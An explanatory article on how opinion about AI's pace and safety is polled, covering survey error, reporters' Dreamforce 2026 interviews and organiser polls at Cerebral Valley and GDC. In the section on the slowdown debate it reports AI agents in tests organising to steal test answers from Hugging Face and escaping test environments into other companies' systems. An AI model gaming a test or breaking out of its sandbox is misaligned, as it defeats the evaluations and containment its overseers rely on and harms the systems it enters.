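# Opinion on the Pace and Safety of AI at Industry and Research Conferences, and How It Is Measured

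## Who is asked, what they are asked, and the basic terms of polling

Reporters, event organisers and social scientists often go to conferences to learn what people who work with artificial intelligence think about the pace of its development and its dangers. Some stop attendees in an exhibition hall and write down a few remarks, while others send a questionnaire to thousands of researchers whose papers a conference has accepted. Journalists and advocates then quote the results as the opinion of "AI experts" or "the industry", and the results often seem to contradict one another.

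Two much-quoted survey results give different impressions of how worried AI researchers are about catastrophe. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, reported that the median researcher in their 2023 survey gave a 5% chance to AI causing human extinction or something about as bad. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, reported that only about 3% of respondents in 2024 named a risk of that kind as their main worry. Both can be correct, because the first survey asked for a probability and the second asked for a single greatest worry. A researcher can put the chance of catastrophe at 5% while worrying more, from day to day, about disinformation.

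### Five kinds of opinion

Reports of "sentiment" about AI tend to mix five things: forecasts of how fast AI will advance, preferences about how fast it should advance, judgements of risk, support for a policy, and general mood.

A forecast is a belief about what will happen, whether or not the person welcomes it. Grace and colleagues asked some of their respondents how many years would pass before there was a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Surprise compares the present with what a person used to expect, and it is easy to misread. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that a slight majority of Americans think AI is developing faster than they expected, but some of them may be delighted by this.

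Polls on preferred pace measure what respondents want to happen. Grace and colleagues asked which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic for humanity's future, and offered five answers from "much slower" to "much faster". About 35% chose one of the slower options, 27% the current speed and 38% one of the faster options. The answers offered affect how the results can be interpreted. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* reports that four in ten respondents to the O'Donovan survey rejected the idea that AI should be developed as quickly as possible, while 29% supported it. Someone content with the current speed would also reject "as quickly as possible", so the four in ten can't all be assumed to want a slowdown.

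A judgement of risk is about how likely or how serious a harm is. In the best-known question of this type, the source of the 5% figure, respondents give the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. Pollsters can also ask for a rating instead of a probability. Grace and colleagues listed eleven scenarios and asked how much concern each deserved over the next thirty years. For the spread of false information, 86% chose "substantial" or "extreme". The team points out that such a rating doesn't show whether the respondent thinks the harm is very likely, very bad, or both.

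Support for a policy is a view about what somebody ought to do. For example, Grace and colleagues also asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research compared with what it does now, and 70% wanted it to be a higher priority. Policies also differ in ways that headlines blur. Slowing AI down means developing it less quickly, pausing means halting for a time, and stopping means ending development. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that the American public would like AI slowed, but that very few people want it stopped.

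A general mood is the vaguest of the five. Pew Research Center (2026) asks Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. In June 2026, 52% were more concerned and 9% more excited. The question is useful for tracking opinion over time because pollsters can repeat it almost unchanged. But "increased use in daily life" could bring to mind a chatbot, a hiring filter or a driverless car, and the answer doesn't show what the respondent expects AI to do by 2030 or wants a government to do about it.

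These opinions are only loosely related, even within one person. About 68% of the researchers who answered Grace and colleagues' survey thought HLMI was more likely to turn out well than badly. Nearly half of those optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. The data would support a headline calling these researchers either hopeful or worried.

### Conferences and the people at them

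Researchers submit papers to a research conference, other researchers review them, and those whose papers are accepted present their work. Many sciences publish mainly in journals, but most machine-learning research is published at conferences, according to the *FAQ* of AI Impacts, the group that runs the Grace survey. The most prestigious are NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, three large annual meetings.

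Companies and events firms run trade conferences, where people come to see products, meet suppliers and find customers. Executives with products to launch give many of the talks. Dreamforce, the annual event of the software company Salesforce, is a leading example.

Research conferences publish the name of every author, often with an email address, so an outsider can write to all of them. Trade conference organisers own their attendee lists and have commercial reasons to keep them private. As a result, social scientists have mostly surveyed authors, while the public usually learns about opinion at trade events from reporters' interviews or the organisers' own polls.

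Five sorts of people matter for what follows, and one person can belong to several of them.

- Authors of research papers know how AI methods work, though often only in one corner of the subject. Most are academics: 77% of the people in the O'Donovan sample worked in universities or research organisations.
- Engineers build and maintain AI systems, see at close range what breaks, and may never publish a paper.
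- Founders and investors see many companies and products, and have money riding on the growth of the industry.
- Customers of a software company buy AI tools or use them at work. They may know no more about how a model works than anyone else with an office job, and when they talk about the pace of AI they may mean the pace of product releases.
- Safety specialists study how AI could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Many of them chose the work because the danger already worried them.

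Some direct evidence shows that these groups answer differently. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts when humanity should build artificial general intelligence, which he defined as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Among respondents from industry, 36% wanted more powerful systems as fast as possible, compared with 23% of academics. Three quarters of the safety researchers answered "eventually, but not soon". These differences are in the expected direction, but the sample included only 18 people from industry and ten safety researchers, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

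Audiences that choose an event for its subject can differ even more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the median attendee put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment between 40% and 60%. The organisers had adapted their question from one that drew a median of 5% from researchers, but they changed its wording and answer format and asked it more than two years later. Those differences may explain some of the gap, but the make-up of the audience probably explains a substantial part of it.

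### One conference of 10,000 people

One example can illustrate the basic terms of polling. Suppose a conference has 10,000 attendees, and we could know what each of them thinks about whether AI is moving too fast.

| Group | People | Think AI is moving too fast |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers | 4,000 | 30% (1,200 people) |
| Customers | 3,000 | 60% (1,800) |
| Authors of papers | 1,500 | 40% (600) |
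| Founders and investors | 1,000 | 20% (200) |
| Safety specialists | 500 | 80% (400) |
| Everyone | 10,000 | 42% (4,200) |

The numbers are invented. No real pollster has such a table, because the bottom line is exactly what a poll tries to estimate.

The *target population* is the whole group a survey is meant to describe. If the headline is "42% of attendees think AI is moving too fast", the target population is these 10,000 people. If it is "42% of AI researchers", the target population is a much larger group scattered around the world. Most of that group is not at the conference, and 3,000 of the people who are there are software customers who do not belong to it.

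The *sampling frame* is the list or place from which the pollster draws people. Here it might be the organiser's list of registered emails. Suppose 1,000 of the customers came on group tickets, so the list has only 9,000 names. *Coverage error* is the error caused by leaving part of the target population out of the frame. The missing customers worry more than the average attendee, so only 3,600 of the 9,000 people on the list, or 40%, think AI is moving too fast. Even if all of them answered, the result would be two points too low. Real gaps in coverage can be far larger. O'Donovan and colleagues found no ready-made list of AI researchers, so they built a frame from people who had written AI papers on the preprint server arXiv. That frame leaves out people who build AI but do not publish there.

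In a *probability sample*, every member of the frame has a known chance of selection. If a computer picks 1,000 names at random from the list of 9,000, each person has a one-in-nine chance. A *convenience sample* consists of people who were easy to reach or who volunteered. A reporter who stands outside the investors' lounge and talks to ten founders and ten engineers should expect about five of the twenty (25%) to say that AI is moving too fast. Two hundred interviews at the same door would give about the same wrong answer but look more reliable. The interviews may still be useful because people explain their reasons, but they can't be used to estimate a percentage for the whole conference.

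The *response rate* is the share of those invited who answered, and it can vary with who is counted as having answered. The O'Donovan team reports a rate of 7.6% for its survey, which includes everyone who started the questionnaire, while AI Impacts gives 4%. The lower figure fits the 4,260 responses that the team analysed, out of 99,516 invitations.

*Nonresponse bias* is the error that arises when the people who answer a poll differ in opinion from those who do not. Of the 1,000 people the computer picked, on average 400 think AI is moving too fast and 600 do not. If the subject line of the invitation is "Is AI moving too fast?", worried people might be twice as likely to open it, so that 20% of them reply, compared with 10% of the others. The pollster would then receive 80 worried answers and 60 others. The response rate would be 14%, about the same as the 15% that Grace and colleagues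 achieved, but the poll would show 57% saying AI is moving too fast, when the true figure is about 40%.

This error arises when people's willingness to answer is linked to their opinion. A low response rate does not produce it by itself. If only 5% of each camp had replied, the pollster would have had 50 answers, 20 of them worried, and the result would have been 40%, the true figure for the list. To guard against this error, the Grace survey paid respondents, sent many reminders, and described its subject in the invitation only as "the future of AI progress".

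The *margin of error* is the range of chance variation for a random sample of a given size. *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023), from the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the pollsters' professional body, explains how it behaves. For a simple random sample it is about 10 percentage points with 100 answers, 3 points with 1,000 and 2 points with 2,000, so it shrinks little beyond about 1,000 answers. With 140 answers it is about 8 points, so our pollster would announce 57%, plus or minus 8. Readers would conclude that the true figure is between 49% and 65%, but it is 42%.

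The arithmetic is correct, but the margin covers only the error that comes from drawing a sample at random. Pew Research Center's *Key things to know about U.S. election polling in 2024* (2024) lists three other sources of error that the margin omits: gaps in coverage, nonresponse, and people misunderstanding the question or misreporting their views. Several studies of election polls suggest that the average total error is about twice what the stated margin implies. In the example, doubling the margin would be just enough to include the true figure, but only by luck, because the 140 answers don't show how lopsided the replies were.

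A margin of error strictly applies only to probability samples. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a margin of 2.9 points for 2,140 American adults from a panel that NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, recruits by random selection. CBS News printed a margin of 2.5 points for its September 2026 poll, although its partner YouGov draws on a panel of volunteers. AAPOR's *Sampling Methods for Political Polling* (2022) warns that a margin can mislead in such cases, because the pollster does not know each person's chance of being selected. It also notes that volunteer samples have sometimes predicted elections as well as random samples, or better.

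A *framing effect* is a change in answers caused by the wording or format of a question, with no change in opinion. Grace and colleagues tested for it by asking half of their respondents for the year by which HLMI would have a given probability, and the other half for the probability of HLMI by a given year. The split was random, so the two groups' opinions should have matched. The first group's answers put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, and the second group's put it 34 years away.

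Results also depend on whether respondents choose from a list or answer in their own words. After the 2008 American election, pollsters asked voters which one issue had mattered most to them. The economy was chosen by 58% when it was on a list of five issues, but only 35% named it when there was no list, according to Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions*. More attendees at the imaginary conference would likewise tick "human extinction" on a list of dangers than would think to write it in an empty box. The researchers surveyed for the 5% figure were asked about extinction directly and put a number on it. Those surveyed for the 3% figure were asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and wrote their answers in an empty box. Even the most common type of answer, malicious use, came from only about 11% of them.

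## Dreamforce, September 2026: reporters' interviews with attendees

In September 2026, CBS News reporters asked people at Dreamforce, Salesforce's annual conference in San Francisco, "What's your deepest fear with AI?", a question much like the O'Donovan team's. They published three attendees' answers, and other local stations ran their own interviews. The conference took place during a public argument about whether AI companies should slow down, but most of the attendees interviewed talked about other things.

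### How the slowdown debate began

The argument grew out of a break-in during OpenAI's July tests of AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks with little supervision. Brumfiel's *What to make of warnings that AI may pose an existential threat* describes how more than a thousand of these agents organised themselves and tried to steal the answers to their test from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers. Agents at Anthropic and Meta also got out of test environments and into other companies' systems, according to ITPro's *Dreamforce 2026 showed AI safety is the new big tech battleground* (2026).

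Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in the second week of September. In *Anthropic CEO calls for AI companies to slow down development*, Anderson Morris reports Coxon's warning that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and that the Hugging Face break-in had convinced him that a more capable group of agents with similar faults could do catastrophic damage. He feared that within six to twelve months such a group could take over the entire internet. His plan had three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, common standards and limits among companies in democracies,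 and an attempt to reach agreement with authoritarian governments. He wrote that pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote the same day that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier", and Elon Musk said Amodei was right, as Financial Express' *'We must slow the pace'* (2026) reports. President Trump called the fear that AI would destroy humanity a hoax. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed principles for legislation.

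### A conference of software customers

Dreamforce ran from 15 to 17 September, opening three days after the essay. Local stations put the expected attendance at about 43,000. Financial Express, an Indian newspaper whose reporter travelled at Salesforce's invitation, put it at about 50,000. Salesforce (2026) also uses that round figure when describing the event in general. Only the organiser can count attendees, and neither figure comes with an explanation of who is included.

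Most attendees do not build AI models. Salesforce sells software that companies use to keep track of their customers, and it advertised the event as three days that could transform every part of a business (Salesforce, 2026). In *Dreamforce 2026 Has One Job*, Morgan (2026) wrote that customers wanted to know where the real value was in Agentforce, the company's line of AI agents. The organisers expected some unease about AI in the workplace, and their session catalogue includes a talk on how to spot "common AI fears across teams".

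### What the executives said on stage

Marc Benioff, Salesforce's chief executive, interviewed the guests, starting with Amodei during the opening keynote, in front of about 12,000 people. Amodei compared AI companies with carmakers after a brake defect causes an accident. A good carmaker, he suggested, would check its own record before pointing at competitors. He wanted companies to be more open and invest more in safety, then agree on industry-wide standards, and then extend the effort to other countries.

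ABC7 San Francisco's *AI leaders call for safety while debating government regulation at Dreamforce* (2026) reports that when Benioff asked Amodei what had shocked him most, he said it was the pace of both economic and technical progress. TechRadar's *'We're going through a new industrial revolution'* (2026) reports that he also said people would still be using only 5 to 10% of AI's possible value if it stopped improving that day. This supports his case for slowing down, since it implies businesses would lose little. It also suited a keynote where Salesforce was promoting products built on Anthropic's models.

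The next speaker was Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, which makes the chips that most AI companies depend on. He said that safety is paramount but is "an engineering problem", and that companies don't have to choose between speed and safety. He said they should move as fast as they can and pause if a product is unsafe or they feel out of control. He saw no need for new laws or regulations, arguing that companies already have commercial reasons not to release something that fails. He had been making similar arguments for months. In July, Axios' *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist* (2026) quoted him warning policymakers not to restrict AI because of scenarios that had not materialised.

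Speaking with Benioff later in the day, Altman said that safety and monitoring have to come before new capabilities, and he criticised companies that promise to be responsible only if their rivals are. He welcomed coordination so that the industry would "have enough time to do this safely", as quoted in BolNews' *AI Safety*. ITPro adds that he was confident both OpenAI and the industry could slow down.

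Benioff took the least definite position. CBS News' *Dreamforce 2026 conference kicks off in San Francisco amid calls for curbs* (2026) quotes him as telling reporters that each company should slow down or speed up as it sees fit and then answer for the results. Asked about Huang's remark on new laws, he told ABC7 that regulations for AI models already exist.

All four men had a business interest in what they said. Albertson (2026) notes in *AI progress and responsibility* that Amodei's and Huang's appearances helped promote products Salesforce released that day, including Koa, a model built on Nvidia's technology.

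### The attendees

Four local news reports quote a total of nine attendees. ABC7 San Francisco published *Dreamforce welcomes more than 43,000 to SF* (2026) two days before the conference opened, and CBS interviewed two vice presidents on the first day. CBS News' *Dreamforce attendees in San Francisco offer thoughts on AI promises, fears* and KTVU's *Artificial intelligence debate top of mind for Salesforce Dreamforce attendees* (2026) are both from the last day.

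| Attendee | Report | Job, if given | What they said |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scott Stafford | ABC7 San Francisco | None | Loves the technology and uses AI "all over the place" |
| Tecla Solari | ABC7 San Francisco | Works in the AI industry | There are dangers and many opportunities |
| Meredith Chandler | CBS News, first day | Vice president of sales at a software company | Workers who do not adapt to AI are falling behind |
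| Demetri Salzaggio | CBS News, first day | Vice president at a corporate travel company | AI has a "shadow side", but he is hopeful, above all about medicine |
| Cornelia Smit | CBS News, last day | None | Fears using AI constantly and not learning anything |
| Nathan Bellet | CBS News, last day | None | Fears "that we don't understand it" |
| Sareena Kazla | CBS News, last day | Builds demos | Fears losing her job to AI |
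| Mandy Auguste | KTVU | None | Some people see only what can go wrong, while others ask how to prevent "doomsday" |
| Doug Keir | KTVU | None | The pace raises wider concerns, but for people like him the issue is data security and whether agents do as asked |

CBS also quoted a tenth person on the first day, a Salesforce marketing executive, who talked about the returns customers were getting from AI. ABC7 quoted two professors. One of them, the computer scientist Yashas Hariprasad, said that companies need to slow down, which none of the nine attendees is on record as saying.

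The last-day CBS report describes its interviewees as people working on the future of AI, at an event for "the brightest minds in tech", but its details do not support that description. Kazla says she builds demos, and the report gives no occupation for the other two, who could be customers, engineers or founders.

Most of the fears in the table concern the attendees' own working lives. Smit worried about her development, Kazla about her job, and Keir about his company's data. On stage, by contrast, Amodei and Altman were responding to agents that had attacked another company, and Coxon's warning a few days earlier was about human extinction.

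Protesters outside the conference also talked about catastrophe. On its last day, dozens marched from OpenAI's headquarters to Anthropic's offices, next to the conference, and on to City Hall. Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026) reports that they wanted companies to pause development of more powerful systems until stronger safeguards and international rules were in place, and that they chalked "Extinction is on the table" on the pavement. World Journal's *Dreamforce場外另一種聲音 示威者籲放慢AI發展*, a Chinese-language report, lists their main concerns as AI acting on its own, cybersecurity and, in the longer term, loss of control.

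Nine interviews can't establish that experts and activists fear catastrophe while ordinary users fear for their jobs. If 3% of the 43,000 attendees, about 1,300 people, would have named loss of control as their greatest fear, a random sample of nine would still include none of them about three times in four. The reporters did not choose people at random, so the true odds are unknown. Two of the answers are also hard to classify. Auguste brought up doomsday herself, and Bellet's fear that "we" do not understand AI might be about loss of control or about something milder.

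### From quotations to findings

Reporters' summaries of attendees' views at Dreamforce differed. Before the opening, ABC7 wrote that attendees "expressed optimism", based on interviews with Stafford and Solari. On the first day, CBS wrote that many people there were not necessarily focused on rogue agents, and followed this with Salzaggio's hopes for medicine. On the last day, KTVU wrote that attendees wanted "to proceed with caution", and quoted Auguste and Keir. The reporters spoke to different people and may well have asked different questions, so the three summaries are not good evidence that the crowd grew more worried during the week. Only CBS's last-day report gives the wording of its questions.

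The executives' remarks went through the same process, although here every reporter could work from the same speeches. The French trade site LeMagIT, in *Dreamforce 2026* (2026), summarised the event as a unanimous rejection of a slowdown by the leaders of the AI giants, with Amodei leaving a small door open. Other outlets reported a split:

- ITPro called it an "impasse" on responsible development.
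- Stanciuc (2026), in *"We don't need any new laws," Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce*, set Huang's call to run as fast as possible against Amodei's wish that the industry check its own record. Garcia (2026), in *Hora de frear?*, told Brazilian readers much the same.
- BolNews put Amodei and Altman on one side and Huang and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, on the other. Zuckerberg had not spoken at Dreamforce but had posted his views online that day.
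- Financial Express counted four distinct positions.

San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, told CBS he was encouraged that all three companies agreed on the need for guardrails.

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "slowdown". ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reports that Altman wrote that progress would continue to be rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be". Nobody on the stage favoured a slowdown if the word means a halt, but if it means any deliberate delay for safety, Amodei and Altman clearly did, and even Huang wanted companies to hold back products they could not vouch for. Lurie's term "guardrails" is even vaguer, covering both Huang's test environments and Amodei's international standards.

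LeMagIT's version is still the hardest to defend. Altman had publicly agreed with Amodei three days before the conference, and on stage he said the industry could slow down. LeMagIT also put him among those who prefer self-regulation to legal constraint. That description fits Huang and Benioff, but OpenAI had been pressing for mandatory national safety requirements days earlier.

Two accounts interpreted one of Altman's remarks differently. He said that there should be "no qualifier" on a company's commitment to safety, meaning that it should not depend on what rivals do. Financial Express took this as a sign that he was close to Amodei's position. Huxiu's *三位AI巨头CEO同台辩论* (2026), a Chinese account, interpreted it as undermining Amodei's call for the industry to act together, and described Altman's support as superficial. The first interpretation seems better to me because, in the essay, Amodei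 committed Anthropic to his first step whether or not anyone else followed.

### How the method shapes the answers

None of the four reports explains how the reporters chose the people they quoted. These were almost certainly convenience samples, probably selected twice, first when a reporter talked to some of the crowd and again when an editor kept the clear and lively answers. A viewer can't tell whether CBS spoke to three people or thirty. KTVU was more open about an earlier story, *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (2026), which ends with a note that the information came from an interview with one organiser.

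CBS reporters wrote that they questioned attendees because of the protesters marching to the entrance. People who have just seen a march against AI may be thinking about its dangers, although the three attendees' answers had little in common with the placards.

The two CBS questions have a larger effect. "What's your deepest fear with AI?" presupposes a fear, and "What is AI's greatest benefit in the future?" presupposes a benefit, so anyone who answers both will sound torn, even someone who hardly worries. Bellet avoided the second question by calling this "a Model T moment" that would change everything, without saying whether for the better. The first question also allows only one fear, so Kazla's answer about her job doesn't show that she thinks extinction unlikely. Neither question is about pace, so Smit might want AI companies to slow down, or she might want them to hurry and plan to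 use their products less herself.

Reporters also like to balance one quotation with another, which shows that people disagree but gives a poor idea of how many are on each side. At the invented conference in the last section, 80% of safety specialists and 20% of investors thought that AI was moving too fast. A reporter who quoted one worried and one unworried person from each group would give the same impression of both. Pairing Amodei with Huang similarly hides the support that Amodei had from Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. It also makes the two men sound further apart than they were, since Amodei did not want to halt progress and Huang wanted companies to stop when a product was unsafe.

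Protest size is no better a measure of opinion. The group behind the September march drew about 400 people in July, according to Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026), but only dozens in September, even after two months of alarming news. The July march was on a Saturday and the September one on a Thursday morning, which probably explains much of the difference.

The national polls taken in the same weeks are far more useful for percentages, but the interviews give some of the reasons for attendees' opinions. Kazla feared for her job because she saw AI doing the work she already does. Salzaggio was hopeful about medicine because he had survived stage 3 colorectal cancer. Chandler said she asked job applicants how they had used AI to improve a workflow, and that having used ChatGPT was not a good enough answer. Her account suggests that people could lose jobs because of AI without being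 replaced by it, since employers may prefer applicants who use it well.

Interviews also record the words people use. Keir wanted to be sure that an agent "is doing what you've asked to do". Safety researchers would recognise the problem, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face were pursuing a goal in a way nobody had asked for. But Keir treated it as an everyday business matter, separate from the wider concerns about pace. If a pollster asked him whether he worried about "losing control of AI", he might say no. A pollster who had read his answer could offer "AI agents doing things I did not ask for" as a separate option, next to Smit's worry about no longer learning.

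CBS made little use of this advantage in its interviews, because the published answers are only a sentence or two long. Bellet's "we don't understand it" could refer to customers who don't know what their software is doing, or to engineers who build AI models and can't fully explain how they work. A follow-up question would have settled which. The long structured interviews that some social scientists hold with researchers leave time for such questions.

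## Polls that organisers run on their own attendees: Cerebral Valley and the Game Developers Conference

Conference organisers know who has registered, so unlike the reporters who stopped people at Dreamforce, they can put one question to everybody and count the answers. But they also decide who gets a ticket and what to ask, and they usually publish a poll to draw attention to their event. The Cerebral Valley AI Summit polls founders and investors, mostly about companies. The Game Developers Conference asks thousands of people who make video games whether generative AI is good or bad for their industry.

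### Who gets into Cerebral Valley

The journalist Eric Newcomer, whose newsletter Newcomer covers startups and venture capital, hosts the summit with two startup founders. The main meeting, in San Francisco in November, draws about 300 people, and there is another in London in the middle of the year.

People apply for a seat. Newcomer advertised tickets for November 2026 at $1,299, with a price of $199 for founders and $2,999 for people in professional services or business development. It mentioned no rate for academics or students in the announcement. These prices favour the founders whom investors and sponsors want to meet, and discourage lawyers and consultants. They also discourage safety researchers who have no employer to pay for the ticket.

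Sponsors affect the event too. In 2026 they included Oracle, IREN and Nebius, which sell computing power for AI, and venture capital firms such as Index Ventures and Bessemer. Seven of the 17 people Newcomer announced as discussion group leaders worked for sponsors. There is no sign that sponsors wrote the poll questions, but they helped shape discussion among the people who answered them, and few sponsors would profit from a slowdown in AI.

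### The seven questions of November 2025

The Cerebral Valley hosts first polled their audience in 2025. Newcomer's *12 Videos from CVAI* explains that they collected the answers in advance and made a game of guessing them on stage. *What insiders really think about the AI race* (Heath, 2025) reports that more than 300 attendees took part. Founders of AI companies were the largest group, followed by investors, other industry professionals and journalists. The organisers put total attendance at "300-plus", so either nearly everyone answered, which would be unusual, or Heath mistook the size of the audience for the number of responses.

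The technology site The Verge published the column under the title *What insiders anonymously think about the AI race*, with all seven questions and the leading answers. One question is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work.

| What the hosts asked | Leading answer | Kind of question |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's annualised revenue at the end of 2026 | $30 billion (median) | Forecast about a company |
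| Nvidia's value at the end of 2026 | $6 trillion (median) | Forecast about a company |
| The year an independent committee will declare that AGI has arrived | 2030 (most common answer) | Forecast about the technology |
| The venture capital firm whose AI investments you envy most | Andreessen Horowitz | Investment preference |
| The private technology companies you would put money in | Anthropic | Investment preference |
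| The company whose model will top a web development leaderboard at the end of 2026 | OpenAI | Forecast about a company |
| The startup worth over $1 billion that you would bet against | Perplexity | Investment preference |

Five of the seven questions are about money, and another is about which company will win a contest. None is about how dangerous AI is, how fast it should advance or what governments should do. Heath summed up the results as "Buy Anthropic. Short Perplexity" ("short" means to bet that a price will fall). The results don't show that AI insiders think mainly about share prices, because the hosts asked them about little else. If the hosts had asked for each person's greatest worry, as the O'Donovan team did, the same people might have named job losses or cyberattacks.

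Renbarger, Weber and Dotan (2025) wrote in the summit's own report, *AI Leaders Tout Agents & Wave Off Bubble Fears*, that there weren't many worries about an AI apocalypse among the 300-plus founders and investors. That may be true, but the poll couldn't have detected such worries. The claim rests on what people said on stage and in conversation at a business event.

The AGI question is the only one about the technology itself, and its answer is hard to interpret. The question refers to an agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI under which an independent committee of experts must decide whether AGI has arrived. Neither company had said who would sit on the committee or how it would decide. Someone who expected AGI in 2027, followed by a long dispute over whether it had arrived, could sensibly have answered 2030. The column also gives only the most common answer, which could have come from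 60% of respondents or from 15%.

Heath thought the answer suggested a lack of faith in near-term progress, although he allowed that the complicated procedure may have affected it. The 2030 date is early compared with researchers' forecasts in the Grace survey, where even the shorter estimate for HLMI was 17 years. The two questions are about different events, so comparing the answers can't show whether founders or researchers expect faster progress. But five years is slow only to people who had been expecting AGI almost immediately.

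Several of the 2025 questions have an advantage over most opinion polls because events will show which answers were right. By January 2027 anyone can check the forecasts for Nvidia, OpenAI and the leaderboard.

### What anonymity adds

The organisers concluded from the 2025 poll that their "bullish audience was a bit more restrained when given anonymity". They cited the forecast for OpenAI, whose revenue they expected to reach $20 billion in 2025. Respondents predicted that it would grow by only $10 billion in 2026, although Renbarger and colleagues had heard many guests speak confidently on stage about the speed of AI improvement.

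This comparison is weak because the speakers were a small, selected part of the audience, and OpenAI's sales are a poor measure of how quickly its models improve. The hosts could have tested the effect of anonymity by asking a random half of the audience to answer under their own names.

Anonymity probably mattered more for the question about which startup to bet against. Harvey, which makes AI software for lawyers, was on that list, and its founder spoke at the summit. An attendee who might need his business or his investors' money would have been unlikely to name his company aloud.

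Anonymity limits what outsiders can check. The published answers don't show whether founders and investors disagreed, or whether journalists in the audience skewed the results. An organiser who keeps no record of who answered also can't compare respondents with attendees who ignored the poll.

A live poll during a session reaches only the people in the room, who answer quickly and with the last few speeches fresh in their minds, whereas a questionnaire sent out beforehand reaches people before they have heard any speakers. The hosts used a live poll in November 2026, so it is risky to compare the results with earlier ones.

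### Is there a bubble?

In June 2026 the hosts asked their London audience whether AI was in a bubble, meaning that investors were paying more for AI companies than the companies would turn out to be worth. Newcomer's *CVAI London* reports that 57 attendees answered anonymously. About 51% chose "yes bubble, not bursting this year", 5% thought it was about to burst, and the rest chose "no bubble, lots of room to run".

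Newcomer reported in a heading that a majority "warn of AI bubble". About 32 people saw a bubble and 25 did not, so the majority would have disappeared if four people had changed their answers. "Warn" is also too strong, because someone could see a bubble without meaning it as a warning. The investor Ilya Fushman, for example, had said cheerfully at the 2025 summit that it is "always a bubble" when a technology is on the rise.

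In the live poll that November, 80% of respondents saw a bubble that they thought would probably deflate in the next year or later, according to Newcomer. They were also almost unanimously optimistic about Anthropic's upcoming initial public offering. The rise from 56% to 80% is weak evidence of growing doubt about AI, because the two polls took place in different cities, with different audiences and methods, and may have offered different options.

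Newcomer called the week of the November summit one of the most turbulent the industry had seen, because of cyberattacks and the forced resignation of Jensen Huang from Nvidia. Ali Ghodsi, who runs the data company Databricks, said on stage that Huang's departure had removed a financial backstop for the whole industry. These events might well have made the audience more nervous about prices.

None of this is direct evidence about the pace of AI. An investor may think AI is advancing extremely fast but that its companies are overpriced. Someone else may see no bubble because they expect slow progress and steady sales.

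### Did AGI disappear from the programme?

Heath, who attended the summit in each of its first three years, titled one of his 2025 notes "No one cares about AGI anymore". He recalled that AGI was a topic throughout the first conference, where one founder said on stage that "we're going to be dead" by the time OpenAI released GPT-10. By 2025, speakers were remarking on how little AGI came up, and most interviews were about business.

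The 2026 programmes partly bear him out. In London, Aidan Gomez, the head of the AI company Cohere, opened the day by saying that AGI had probably already arrived. Seven months earlier, an audience in San Francisco had chosen 2030 as the most likely year for an official declaration of AGI. The difference suggests that people use the term loosely. Gomez then talked about sales to large companies and Western dependence on American models.

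Newcomer published short summaries of all 13 stage conversations from November 2026. None of them mentions AGI or slowing down, although Amodei had published his call for a slowdown two months earlier. The main subjects were the cost of computing, competition in chips, Huang's resignation and how to sell AI agents. The organisers had booked Amodei, the best-known advocate of slower development, to speak, but he withdrew as Anthropic prepared to sell its shares.

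Speakers did discuss safety, in terms that suited the audience. Nikesh Arora of the security company Palo Alto Networks talked about defending businesses against AI agents. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, argued that the industry's biggest risk is AI being concentrated in a few laboratories, and that many moderately capable models would be safer. His new company helps businesses own such models.

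Heath's observation is good evidence about what the industry wants to discuss in public, but "no one cares" is a stronger claim than it supports. Organisers invite speakers to talk about particular topics, and founders on stage are talking to possible customers, so even a complete transcript would not show that they had stopped believing in AGI or worrying about it.

### The game developers' survey

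On 12 November 2026, the day of the San Francisco summit, *GDC survey captures changing game professional views of AI adoption* (Takahashi, 2026) covered new results from a very different group, video game professionals. The Game Developers Conference (GDC) brings people who make and sell video games to San Francisco every March. Its organisers, part of the events company Informa, have published an annual survey, *State of the Game Industry*, for more than a decade.

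The Game Developers Conference (GDC) survey is not limited to attendees. Trade sites openly invite their readers to take part, as 80 Level did in *The Game Industry's Annual Pulse Check*. In GDC's *2026 State of the Game Industry*, published in January, 40% of respondents had not attended the conference in the past ten years.

This kind of recruitment can reach developers whom a poll in a conference hall might miss because they have lost their jobs or can't afford the trip. It also reaches people who refuse to travel. In the January 2026 edition, 31% of respondents outside the United States had cancelled travel there because of immigration or gender identity policies.

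Nobody knows how many people saw the invitation, so there is no response rate, and nonresponse bias is hard to judge. With a mailing list, the organiser knows how many names are on it, but the list includes people who are interested in the event but stayed at home. GDC reports margins of error of two or three points for its surveys, even though it does not draw a random sample.

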